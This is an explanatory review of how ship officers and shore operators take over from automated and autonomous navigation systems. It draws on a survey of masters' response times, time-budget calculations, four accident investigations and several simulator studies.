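The project presented its results in September 2023. *News 3.23* (2023), the newsletter of Fraunhofer CML, which built the navigation system, reports that the partners tested everything they had developed in real runs. The officer takes over through the new display at the end of the unattended period, and the system requests help if a situation is unclear. Hochgeschurz and colleagues had left for later research the question of whether the display hands over a watch as well as an officer does. The newsletter's report of successful runs doesn't answer it, because it gives no takeover times, error counts or comparison with a human handover.

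The risk study by Yildiz and colleagues compared attended and unattended bridges on paper. It used fault trees, which trace the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and event trees, which trace what can follow. It took its probabilities from published literature. Such a study can show where a failed takeover would do the most harm, but not how often officers would fail to take over.

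The intended waters were also not very demanding. Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement says the system is for the open sea, where there is less traffic, and that the aim is to extend it gradually to denser traffic, where crews most need relief. Unexpected calls would probably come more often in denser traffic and leave less time to respond.

### A display for an operator who has been looking elsewhere

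An operator ashore doesn't have to get to the bridge, but may have been attending to another ship. In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019) divided such an operator's work into gathering information, deciding and acting, and identified how each task could fail. This division is useful because different failures need different remedies. An operator who reads the CPA of the wrong target needs a clearer display, while one who reads it correctly and then waits too long may need a deadline.

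Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), proposed a display that attempts both. It opens by itself when an alarm goes off and gathers what that particular emergency calls for. It has three functions:

1. It shows the present situation at a glance, leaving out whatever the operator doesn't need.
2. It shows how the system reads the situation and what it intends to do.
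3. It gives the operator simple means of overriding the system.

A timer counts down to the operator's deadline for deciding. The display also shows what the system will do if the timer runs out.

In Porathe's example, a ship approaches from starboard. A solid green line marks the system's choice, a turn to starboard behind the other ship, with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines mark other manoeuvres that comply with the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines mark those that don't. The operator can click any line, or press a button and take the joystick.

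Porathe's scheme differs from the B ZERO procedure in who steers while the officer decides what to do. In B ZERO's unexpected takeover, the officer takes control and then chooses among recommendations. In Porathe's scheme, the system is already carrying out its preferred plan when the operator starts paying attention, and it continues unless overruled. This is meant to avoid what happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the automation lost its airspeed readings and handed the aircraft to pilots who were not ready. However, the operator may take over halfway through a turn. Reversing the turn could confuse the other ship, which may already have responded, so an operator who doubts the plan has to weigh the risk of continuing a poor manoeuvre against the risk of making an erratic one.

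Porathe concedes that the display will not open if the system hasn't detected a problem, and that the operator will lose time on irrelevant information if the system has misdiagnosed it. The proposal was desk research, and Porathe had not tried it on operators.

The display is meant for decisions to be made within the next one to ten minutes. Porathe thinks the system must handle anything more urgent alone. Whether one minute is realistic depends on how long people take to understand what they are looking at.

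### What 47 masters remember

The closest thing to data on this for merchant ships comes from Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. They reasoned that a ship is already, in a sense, autonomous to a master who is off the bridge, because it sails without the master's involvement until somebody calls, and the master then arrives knowing little about the situation. They surveyed 47 master mariners online, of whom 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average.

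The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Years of service had practically no correlation with the time needed (−0.007).

Wróbel and colleagues also asked about particular calls.

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
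|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the bridge and understand | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The masters had about a fifth less time in the most stressful cases but were no quicker. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to any emergency call and find out how urgent it is when they arrive. Since the masters allowed themselves twice as long for routine calls, a navigation system's alarm should at least show whether the call is routine or an emergency.

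The averages, three minutes needed and eight available, don't show how often a master had too little time. The slowest emergency estimate was 10 minutes, which is longer than the average time available in the most stressful cases. Masters most often named collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the officers of the watch had called them too late, since the masters must have dealt with such situations many times.

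The masters rated human handovers above alarms. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 found the handover by the officer of the watch effective and one found it ineffective. Eighteen found the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective and 11 found them ineffective. This raises concern about any system that must hand over without a human officer, but it doesn't directly assess the B ZERO display. A conventional bridge alarm typically reports that one figure has crossed one limit, and B ZERO's designers wanted to show much more.

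Nobody mentioned fire on board when asked for the usual reasons for a call. It came up only when the question was about the most stressful call. Engineers who set operating limits by asking mariners what normally goes wrong could leave out the same kind of event.

All these figures are what a small group of volunteers recalled from conventional ships, and Wróbel and colleagues say the sample can hardly be called representative. They asked for the time needed to reach the bridge and gain situation awareness, but in discussing the results they say the answers leave out the walk there. If so, the true times are longer. They may be longer still for a backup officer, who would find no colleague on the bridge to explain what has happened. Wróbel and colleagues also cite studies in which people already at the controls, a position closer to that of an operator ashore, needed around 20 seconds or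 more to take over. Reactions measured in bridge simulators are a better guide than either the recollections or these studies.

### The time budget at 18 knots

For a takeover to succeed, the warning must come early enough to cover everything that follows it:

warning time > travel + understanding + decision + manoeuvre

A ship at 18 knots travels 0.9 nautical miles in the three minutes an average master needs, and 3 miles in the ten minutes needed by the slowest. Nine of the 47 masters gave a figure of five minutes for an emergency, in which time the ship would travel 1.5 miles. Eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are among the faster merchant vessels.

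The last term, the manoeuvre, is easy to underestimate because a turn takes time to open up a gap. Suppose the container ship is now heading north at 18 knots and a tanker on its starboard side is heading west at 12 knots on a collision course. The officer wants to pass one mile clear by turning 40 degrees to starboard. By the geometry, the ship must be on its new course 6.3 minutes before the collision would have happened. The table's figures of one minute for the decision and one minute for the turn itself are assumptions.

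| | Average master | Slowest master |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the bridge and understand | 3 min | 10 min |
| Decide | 1 min | 1 min |
| Turn the ship | 1 min | 1 min |
| Open a gap of one mile on the new course | 6.3 min | 6.3 min |
| **Warning needed before the collision** | **11.3 min** | **18.3 min** |
| Distance to the tanker when the alarm must sound | 4.1 miles | 6.6 miles |

If the alarm sounds only eight minutes before the collision, the average master still turns the ship in time, but passes the tanker at a little under half a mile. The slowest master is still working out what is happening when the ships collide. The ship's manoeuvre takes up more than half of the 11.3 minutes, which limits how much a better display can shorten the total. A sharper turn would save some time, if there is room for it.

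### Early warnings and false alarms

Sounding the alarm at 7 miles instead of 4 would give the officer more time, but many encounters that look dangerous at 7 miles turn out to be safe. The other ship alters course, as the rules require it to, or a small error in its estimated course has made the CPA look smaller than it is.

In an invented example, a ship has 200 encounters in a month and an officer is needed in two of them. An alarm set at 18 minutes catches both but also goes off in a tenth of the others, so about one call in eleven is genuine. Set at 11 minutes, it goes off in only a fiftieth of the others, and one call in three is genuine, but an officer who takes ten minutes to respond will be too late for the genuine calls. The earlier alarm gets the officer up unnecessarily some twenty times a month, and the officer may reasonably begin to respond more slowly.

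Splitting the alarm in two would ease this problem. An early notice could bring the officer to the bridge while the system keeps control, and a later one could request the takeover only if the danger persists. An unnecessary early notice would disturb the officer's rest but not the ship. The early notice would also make some unexpected takeovers more like expected ones, because the officer would have several minutes to look at the traffic before taking control. The company could also shorten the officer's travel time by requiring whoever is on standby to stay within a minute or two of the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues compare the arrangement to unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer may rest in a cabin. The comparison is fair for the sleeping arrangements, but less so for the time pressure when two ships are closing.

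### If nobody answers

Hochgeschurz and colleagues' list of the display's tasks has no step for when the officer does not come. The bridge watch alarm on existing ships is a partial model. It sounds on the bridge if the officer shows no sign of activity, then alerts the master or another officer, and then further crew. A navigation system could call further crew in the same way, but the time budget would restart with each new person, and the ships would be closer together by then.

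If the officer does not respond in time, the ship must act alone. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, report Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism of the scale of automation used for cars. One level of the scale relies on a person to respond when the automation requests it. Inagaki and Sheridan wanted a separate level to make explicit that the vehicle will bring itself to a minimum risk condition, the safest state it can reach, if the person fails to respond in time.

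A car's fallback is usually to stop, but a ship's depends on where it is. Porathe recalls that an earlier European project, MUNIN, planned for an uncrewed ship to stop if it lost contact with the shore, and argues that this isn't always the wisest choice. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 miles, the ship might as well carry on for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then stop and hold its position or anchor. Meanwhile, it would broadcast recorded warnings and show the proper signals. Porathe would also keep a copy of the ship's software running ashore on the same data. If the link failed, the copy could still show what the ship was probably doing, though its estimate would soon be out of date.

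Leaving a Channel lane unaided is a demanding manoeuvre for a system that has just requested help. The fallback therefore needs its own operating limits, and the ship has to begin it while still within them, which makes the officer's deadline earlier. In the crossing with the tanker, if the fallback is the same 40-degree turn, the system must start it 7.3 minutes before the collision. An alarm 11.3 minutes before the collision would leave the officer four minutes to arrive, understand the situation and decide, and Porathe's timer would start from four minutes.

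The Dutch research institute MARIN concluded that a competent operator must remain in the wheelhouse of an inland vessel steered from the shore unless the vessel can hold a safe position or track by itself when the data link fails completely.

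## Accidents in which crews misread automation or failed to take control

A time budget for a takeover assumes that an alarm will reach the officer and that the ship will respond once the officer has control. In four well-documented accidents between 1995 and 2024, one of these assumptions was wrong, although qualified officers were on the bridge the whole time. One accident began with a loose antenna cable, and investigators found no mechanical fault behind the other three.

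### Royal Majesty: a position that no longer came from satellites

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

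The error began 52 minutes after departure, when, as the NTSB established, the antenna cable of the satellite (GPS) receiver pulled partly apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed and takes no account of wind or current. It gave four signs of the change:

- a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch, lasting one second in all;
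- the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about 3 inches high;
- a code in its data output that marked the position as invalid;
- a closed switch that could have set off an external alarm, had anyone connected one.

The autopilot was not programmed to handle the invalid code, so it kept steering by the false position. The NTSB explains that the autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate, and would sound a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Because the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions were wrong in the same way and the alarm did not sound. Wind and sea pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot for more than a day.

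The officers plotted the receiver's position on the chart every hour. The map on their radar screen relied on the same receiver, so the chart and the radar agreed. Other evidence became available during the last four hours:

- **18:45.** The chief officer picked up a radar echo where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes should have been. Glare from the setting sun hid the object itself, but the officer told the master that the ship had passed the buoy.
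- **About 20:30.** Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes are normally too far away to see. The second officer, by then on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
- **20:42.** A fishing vessel radioed a cruise ship to tell it that it was in an unusual place for one. The US Coast Guard later judged that the call conveyed no urgency.
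- **21:45.** The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. The officer said yes, which was untrue.
- **Shortly after 22:10.** A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. Again the officer did nothing.

The second officer later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar had perhaps failed to pick up the buoy. The officer relied on the GPS to conclude that the buoy was there, when he or she should have used the buoy to check the GPS.

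At about 22:20 the ship veered without warning. The second officer immediately switched to manual steering, and the master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded before the helmsman could carry out the master's order to turn.

The watch officers failed to read the input data correctly. They all knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen the letters before, but they testified that they had not noticed them on this voyage. They could have taken manual control without difficulty, but this would not have helped because they did not know where the ship was.

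The bridge also had a second position receiver, which used the land-based Loran-C radio system and showed the right position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that a comparison of the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 showed them about a mile apart. This is hard to accept, because if the error grew steadily, it was already about 14 miles.

### John S. McCain: steering that had moved to another console

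At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), calls the event that preceded the collision a "perceived loss of steering" because the steering had not failed.

The destroyer was overtaking the tanker in a busy one-way lane. Its crew controlled the steering and engines from touchscreens and, as the shipping news site Riviera explains, could transfer either control to another station on the bridge. They were transferring engine control to the lee helm, a separate console from the helm. According to NTSB findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, a crew member accidentally transferred the steering there too. The helmsman found that the helm no longer turned the ship and concluded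 that the steering had failed.

According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the crew could transfer the steering by accident because they had the system in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against this. The port and starboard throttles were at different settings, so the propellers pushed unevenly, and the crew in after steering, an emergency steering position near the stern, briefly put the rudder to port. Both actions then helped put the destroyer in the tanker's path.

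The crew did not understand the system's modes well enough. When the wheel has no effect, the steering may have broken or another console may have control. If the steering has broken, the crew needs to steer from the emergency position at the stern. If another console has control, they need to find out which one and take control back. This crew wrongly believed the steering had broken, and one of their emergency measures added a rudder order in the wrong direction.

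They also lost track of the traffic while they dealt with the controls. The Washington Examiner reported in *'30 seconds'* that some of those on watch did not know a collision was coming until it happened. Nobody on the destroyer warned nearby ships by radio, although the emergency procedure required it. The NTSB accepted that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time.

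### Manawanui: an autopilot that nobody switched off

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui was surveying uncharted water beside a reef in Samoa with 75 people on board (New Zealand Defence Force, 2025). Two azimuth thrusters, which are propeller units that swivel, drove and steered the ship. The officer of the watch set the direction and power of both thrusters in manual control, but orders to turn them had no effect while the autopilot was on.

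The navy's investigators used the bridge recording to reconstruct events almost to the second in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*.

| Time | On the bridge | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Autopilot on | Heads for the reef on 340° at about 6 knots |
| 18:14:47 | Officer orders a turn to starboard | Stays on 340° |
| 18:15:57 | Officer, having raised the power to about 75%, reports no steering to starboard | Stays on 340° |
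| 18:16:43 | Officer orders the thrusters astern | Thrusters do not swing round as ordered |
| 18:17:00 | Officer raises the power to 100% | Thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:20 | Captain arrives and hears that the engines are full astern | Gathers speed |
| 18:17:59 | Captain tells the officer to turn instead of going astern | Strikes the reef at 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Crew switches the autopilot off | Thrusters respond |

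The attempts to stop the ship increased the thrusters' power but didn't change their direction, so the ship ran onto the reef faster. Everyone got off, and the ship sank the next day.

On Manawanui, the first order to turn came 99 seconds after the autopilot was started. The officer had steered by hand a few minutes earlier and so had the skill to do so. The crew then took almost 13 minutes to discover why the ship would not respond. The 47 masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues thought they needed about three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. Manawanui's officers were already on the bridge but misdiagnosed the problem.

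The captain's arrival did not correct the officer's mistaken belief that the engines were full astern and not working. The captain had 39 seconds before the impact and was told this as if it were a fact. Masters in the survey generally valued a spoken handover, but it can also pass on a mistake.

The crew thought they had lost control of the thrusters, but the autopilot was still on. The emergency card for a thruster failure would have saved them time, because its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual. That step would have fixed the problem even if the officer following the card did not understand it. The Court treated the failure to use the card as one of the direct causes, along with the heading towards land and the loss of awareness that the autopilot was on.

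Investigators worked out when the autopilot had been on from the recorded thruster angles, because in that mode the port thruster stays in line with the ship while the starboard thruster steers. An officer who knew this could in principle have recognised the mode in the same way. The officers did not know which mode they were in and so never resumed manual control. The accident therefore involves both understanding the system and taking over control.

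### Aratere: a takeover button with a hidden condition

The crew of the New Zealand ferry Aratere understood that the autopilot was turning the ship and that they had to stop it, but they could not get the steering back. The country's Transport Accident Investigation Commission published its findings in *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026).

The ferry left Picton on the evening of 21 June 2024. An experienced master who was relearning the ship was in charge of the departure, supervised by the master in command. At 21:26:30 the relearning master pressed "execute" on the autopilot, expecting a turn of 3 degrees. But the ferry had passed the point for that turn 36 seconds earlier, and the autopilot had moved on to the next turn in its programme, which was 34 degrees. The autopilot immediately began turning the ferry towards the shore.

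The master in command noticed after 31 seconds. The helmsman pressed the takeover button at the wheel and turned hard to port, without effect. The officer of the watch tried the same button, and the master tried another console.

Interislander, the operator, had replaced the ferry's steering controls a few weeks before. The new equipment transferred control between consoles only if their rudder orders were within 2 degrees of each other. Holding the button down for five seconds would have forced the transfer to the wheel. The crew knew about neither the condition nor the override, and the equipment didn't clearly show why the transfer had failed. On ordinary passages they lined up the controls before a transfer, as good practice requires, so the condition had seldom mattered in the 83 crossings since the refit. They recalled one earlier transfer that had gone wrong in a similar way.

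The crew could also take control with two small tillers on the bridge, which connected directly to the steering gear and overrode all other steering controls. Somebody engaged them 64 seconds after the master noticed the turn, and both rudders moved to port. By then the ferry had travelled roughly 400 metres at 13 knots, and it ran aground 44 seconds later. New Zealand's rules require an emergency steering drill at least every three months, but the crew had not yet held one with the new equipment.

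Of the four accidents, this is the clearest failure to resume manual control. The crew quickly made the right decision and knew how to steer, but they didn't know one fact about that ship's equipment.

Earlier in the accident, the autopilot did something its operator had not expected. The Commission thought a proper briefing before departure, with clear roles for each person, would very likely have led the crew to avoid the turn or detect it sooner. The master in command was supervising a colleague and monitoring the ship's track at the same time.

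### Training, design and procedure as rival causes

Each investigation found fault with training, but none treated it as the whole explanation.

| Ship | Training | Design | Procedure and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Company had not ensured that officers knew the automated features | Deficiencies in the integrated bridge system | Poor operating procedures; second officer ignored cues |
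| John S. McCain | Insufficient | Backup mode lacked a safeguard | Weak oversight by the navy; control transfer close to traffic |
| Manawanui | Missing thruster courses and ship-specific certificates | Not among the twelve contributing factors | Emergency card not used; poor planning and risk management |
| Aratere | None on the two conditions for taking control | No clear message after a failed transfer | Weak briefing; no structured comparison of old and new controls |

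The evidence for training is strongest on Aratere because the crew lacked such specific knowledge. A technician had given one master a five-minute introduction to the new controls, which that master passed on to others when there was a chance. The first project manager had noted that the crew needed training from the manufacturer, but the contract included none. The Commission judged it very likely (a probability above 90% on its scale) that trained officers would have regained the steering before the grounding.

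A different design might also have helped. On 3 July 2025, more than a year after the grounding, Aratere's crew again had trouble taking over from the autopilot, and only one of the two rudders came under manual control. They broke off their approach to a narrow channel and recovered the steering. Kongsberg, the manufacturer, then widened the limit from 2 degrees to 15 and added a status message to the screen. On the night of the grounding, the autopilot had begun its turn with 9 degrees of rudder. If it was still holding about that much when the crew pressed the button with the wheel amidships, they would have gained control under the wider limit.

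Training explains less about the Royal Majesty accident. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on watch aboard the ship, and the second officer had stood watches alone for about three weeks. Both missed the same two sets of letters on a small display. A general course on integrated bridges would not necessarily have made either of them look at it, but regular practice in comparing the two receivers might have exposed the error within hours, as might an external alarm. The NTSB linked the officers' performance to error-inducing equipment design and an inefficient display layout, but its statement of probable cause begins with overreliance on the automation and includes the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

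Sources differ on what caused the John S. McCain collision. Riviera blamed the touchscreens in its headline. The NTSB, as quoted by Professional Mariner, attributed the collision to a lack of effective oversight by the US Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists failures by leaders and watchstanders, including the decision to transfer engine control in congested water. These accounts are compatible, because if a console allows accidental transfers of control, the crew needs to be able to recognise one and the captain needs to wait for open water before rearranging the controls. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the navy, including permanent guidance for destroyers with this bridge system, according to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*.

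The Manawanui inquiry shows that an officer can hold a certificate without having completed the required training. The navy requires a "platform endorsement", which confirms that an officer understands a particular ship's systems and handling. The captain and the supervising officer on the bridge had none. The officer of the watch had one, but the Court found that this officer had not completed the necessary courses and should not have been eligible. It concluded that gaps in ship-specific training and in survey experience together contributed to the grounding, but did not go as far as finding that a thruster course would have led the officer to check the autopilot. The crew had also planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning but did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef.

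### What the accident record leaves out

Aratere's recovery in July 2025 is a rare example of a successful takeover in an official report. It probably became public because the Commission was already investigating the ship. Four failed takeovers could have come from forty attempts or forty thousand, so nobody can calculate a failure rate without a count of the successful ones.

Hindsight also changes how the evidence looks. Red lights that should have been too far away to see are an obvious warning to a reader who knows about the shoal, but the second officer of Royal Majesty heard about them while the GPS and the radar map both showed the ship on track. Hindsight also affects statements about what a trained crew would have done. The Commission's "very likely" is an informed judgement, but no one has tested it by putting trained and untrained crews through Aratere's last two minutes.

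The records also have gaps. After Royal Majesty's owners dismissed the second officer, the officer was no longer in the United States to answer further questions, including whether he or she was the person who had spoken to the fishing vessels by radio. Manawanui's investigators recovered the hard drives of its electronic chart system but could not extract usable data in time.

A larger difficulty is that all four ships had conventional automation, which held a heading, followed a programmed track or passed orders from a console to the rudders. None of it detected other ships and chose a manoeuvre around them, so these accidents provide almost no evidence about whether officers can understand a planner's choices. Aratere is the closest case because its autopilot made a turn the crew had not expected, but the autopilot was only carrying out the next entry in a list.

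The simpler failures can still occur on an autonomous ship, because its planner depends on a satellite position and sends its commands through an autopilot. The officer has to take control from both the planner and the autopilot. The crews in these accidents were awake and on the bridge. Manawanui had a supervising officer beside the officer of the watch, and Aratere had two masters, whereas a backup officer may be alone.

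### Collisions involving uncrewed vessels

On 19 September 2025, the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 collided with Iceni Legend, a boat that carries technicians to offshore wind turbines, in the Greater Gabbard wind farm off eastern England. Riviera reported that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch had opened an investigation. The important questions for the backup role are whether anyone was supervising X-18 at the time, what that person could see, and whether they had any chance to intervene.

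CHIRP, a British programme that publishes confidential incident reports, describes what may be the same accident in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The crewed boat was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew reportedly did not see the uncrewed vessel, which lay low in the water and sank immediately after the collision. To avoid the collision, a remote operator would have needed to notice that the other crew had not seen the uncrewed vessel, and to move it out of the way even if the collision regulations gave it priority.

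CHIRP adds that remote operations teams often consist of experienced people with conventional deck officer qualifications, and that training and certification are lagging behind the technology. The officers on Royal Majesty and Aratere also held valid certificates, but these did not cover the details of the equipment involved in the accidents.

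## Simulator experiments on judging when to step in

Accident reports seldom cover successful takeovers. Simulator experiments record both successes and failures, and can include encounters in which the best response is to leave the system alone. Some researchers warn the officer before handing over the ship and show what the system plans to do. Others hand it over without notice, or introduce a fault and see who notices.

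### A warning, a plan and one to two minutes

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes an experiment with seven final-year deck officer students in Norway, each with at least two years at sea. The students were to imagine that they were responsible for eight ships from a control centre ashore. They knew where the ships were but not what was happening around each one. When a warning showed that a ship needed attention, the student went to its simulated bridge, which had radar, two electronic charts and a 120-degree view. A dotted red line on one chart showed the manoeuvre the system proposed. The autopilot would begin the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the warning unless the student took over.

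An experienced navigator, not planning software, had drawn the proposed routes in advance, though the students did not know this. Drawing them in advance let the researchers control exactly which plans were good and which were poor.

The scenarios took place in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide, with traffic based on real encounters chosen from records of 1,010 ferry crossings there. The students' ship was an 80-metre container vessel crossing the coastal ferries' route. In one scenario, it had to give way to a northbound ferry on its starboard side, while a ship to port had to give way to it. The proposed route passed behind the ferry, so the right response was to do nothing. Three experts judged each scenario independently. In four of the eight scenarios, the proposal was poor enough that the student should have stepped in, although Madsen and colleagues say none of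 these proposals would have led to a collision.

Seven students and eight scenarios gave 56 runs. Each run had one of four outcomes: a necessary intervention made in time (a true positive, TP), a necessary intervention missed or made too late (a false negative, FN), a needless intervention (a false positive, FP), or a sound plan left alone (a true negative, TN). Three measures follow from the counts:

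sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all runs

Sensitivity is the share of necessary interventions that the officer makes in time, and specificity is the share of sound plans that the officer leaves alone. Neither means much alone, because an officer who always takes over has perfect sensitivity and one who never does has perfect specificity. With four poor plans and four sound ones, both would be right half the time without looking at the traffic. The table compares them with the two students who differed most.

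| | Interventions in 8 scenarios | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes over | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Student 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Student 4 | 2 | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0.75 or 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Never takes over | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Student 1 caught every poor plan but also overrode three of the four sound ones. Student 4 missed at least two poor plans. Missed and needless interventions were equally common across the seven students combined, so the group did not tend to intervene too often or too rarely, although individual students clearly did. A company could therefore learn little about the officer on duty from the group's average.

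Accuracy varied even more between scenarios than between students. In one scenario, all seven students correctly took over, giving an accuracy of 1.0. In another, five of the seven took over although the plan was sound, giving an accuracy of 0.29. That scenario included a misleading situation taken from real life, in which a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship although the rules made the ferry the stand-on vessel. An officer who expected the ferry to follow the rules would have predicted its movements wrongly.

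Two of those five needless interventions led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships come dangerously near each other. The students did not realise this, and in interviews afterwards they still thought they had understood the traffic and acted well. This is probably the experiment's most troubling result for backup officers, because someone who does not notice a mistake has no reason to correct it or act differently next time.

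### Feeling that one understands

After the runs, the students marked on a scale how easy it was to understand how the system arrived at its suggestions. The average was 59%. The researchers found no clear connection between these ratings and either how accurately the students judged when to step in or how often they took over.

If the team numbered the students the same way throughout, the two in the table gave nearly the same rating but differed in how often they took over. Student 1 gave 74% and took over seven times, while student 4 gave 72% and took over twice. Student 7, who had the best accuracy, gave 59% and was the least willing to rely on the system for critical decisions.

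With only seven people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, so a moderate connection could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result means that a company should not accept an officer's feeling of understanding as proof that the officer understands.

One encounter suggests why the link might be weak. Two ships approached from starboard, and the students thought the system would turn to port and pass ahead of both. The planned route actually passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The plan was still poor, so a student who overrode it was credited with a correct intervention even if they did so because they had misread it.

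Five of the seven students told Madsen and colleagues that suggestions became much harder to interpret when the system had to account for more than one ship. With a single ship crossing from starboard, a proposed turn to starboard implies that the system has detected the ship and worked out that it has to give way. With three ships, the same turn drawn on the chart could have several explanations. All seven students asked for a way to run the situation forward and see the outcome, and three wanted the chart to mark which ships the system had taken into account.

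Several students who intervened needlessly accepted the plan but wanted to carry it out at once instead of waiting for the autopilot. Turning early is good practice for a give-way ship, and the system gave the students no way to approve a plan and start it immediately, so part of the low specificity reflects the system's design. The quickest intervention came 15 seconds after the warning, which left little time to examine the plan, though a simple crossing may not need much examination.

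The 56 runs came from seven people who had never worked with the system before, so they are not independent evidence. The method also excludes any scenario on which the experts disagree. This makes the scoring fair, but it removes the encounters that are hardest to judge, so accuracy at sea could be lower in difficult traffic. Much of a voyage is far simpler than these eight encounters, though, and the students did well in the simple ones.

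### Navigators and gamers supervising ferries

The Norwegian students always received a warning. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested people with a warning and without one. Their 32 participants supervised simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre ashore. Each dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator, and a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the event and seize control. (Elsewhere in this field, "takeover" covers both.)

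The researchers varied five conditions, each with two settings:

- **Skill:** experienced navigators or video game players.
- **Monitoring time:** 5 or 30 minutes of passive watching before the event.
- **Number of vessels:** one or three.
- **Time available:** 20 or 60 seconds to respond.
- **Decision support:** present or absent.

Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or had no decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

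The finding on skill differs between versions of the paper. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), in an earlier version under the same title, reported that skill mattered in combination with the number of vessels and with decision support, and that the difference favoured the gamers. According to the published version, both groups had transferable skills and neither excelled. The experiment had 32 participants and five conditions with two settings each, which make 32 combinations. It could therefore compare 16 people with 16 others on each condition, but it had very few people in any one combination, so claims about combinations are much less secure than claims about time or the number of vessels alone. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data for all 32 participants, so other researchers can test how much the result depends on the method of analysis.

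In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) used the data to estimate how likely an operator is to make an error under given conditions. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. They linked a condition to a measure of performance only if a statistical test found a significant relationship. They set each probability to the frequency observed in the runs, so if an operator responded late in two of eight runs under the same conditions, the estimated probability of a late response would be 0.25.

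Time available had the greatest effect on how well operators took over, followed by task complexity and whether they had a warning beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the time available, and experience had no significant effect. This supports the first analysis but is not independent of it, because the participants are the same. The individual probabilities are also based on little data. With 32 people and two events each, any combination of three conditions covers about eight runs at most, so a single different response would change the estimate by more than ten percentage points.

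The simulated vessel was a copy of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry designed to cross a canal about 100 metres wide in Trondheim. Twenty seconds of warning is plausible there, but a container ship at 18 knots covers about 185 metres in that time and barely begins to turn. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many seconds of warning a shipping company's officers need. The setting may also explain why navigators had no advantage. Watching small craft on a screen and reacting within a minute is similar to playing a video game, and leaves little room for the kind of judgement navigators acquire on ocean passages. Half an hour is also a short time to test boredom, since a watch usually lasts four hours.

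### Sudden control behind a whiteboard

In Japan, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision*, studied what happens when an automated system suddenly hands control to an officer on board. They hid the display behind a whiteboard until the scenario began, so participants had not seen the traffic before they had to avoid a collision with another vessel. The researchers compared students, officers and captains by whether they collided, how long they took to respond and what they did first.

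Among those who avoided a collision, the students and officers responded relatively quickly. They judged that they did not have enough time to understand the situation, so they acted first to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they gathered the information they needed before acting.

Judged on response time alone, the captains would thus have ranked as the weakest group, but they used that time to look at the situation before acting. An early action such as slowing down can give the officer time to think, but it may also be the wrong action, and it changes the encounter for the other ship before the officer has worked out who should give way. Looking first avoids that risk but uses up sea room. If the warning is short enough, the captains' method may fail while the students' method of acting first still works.

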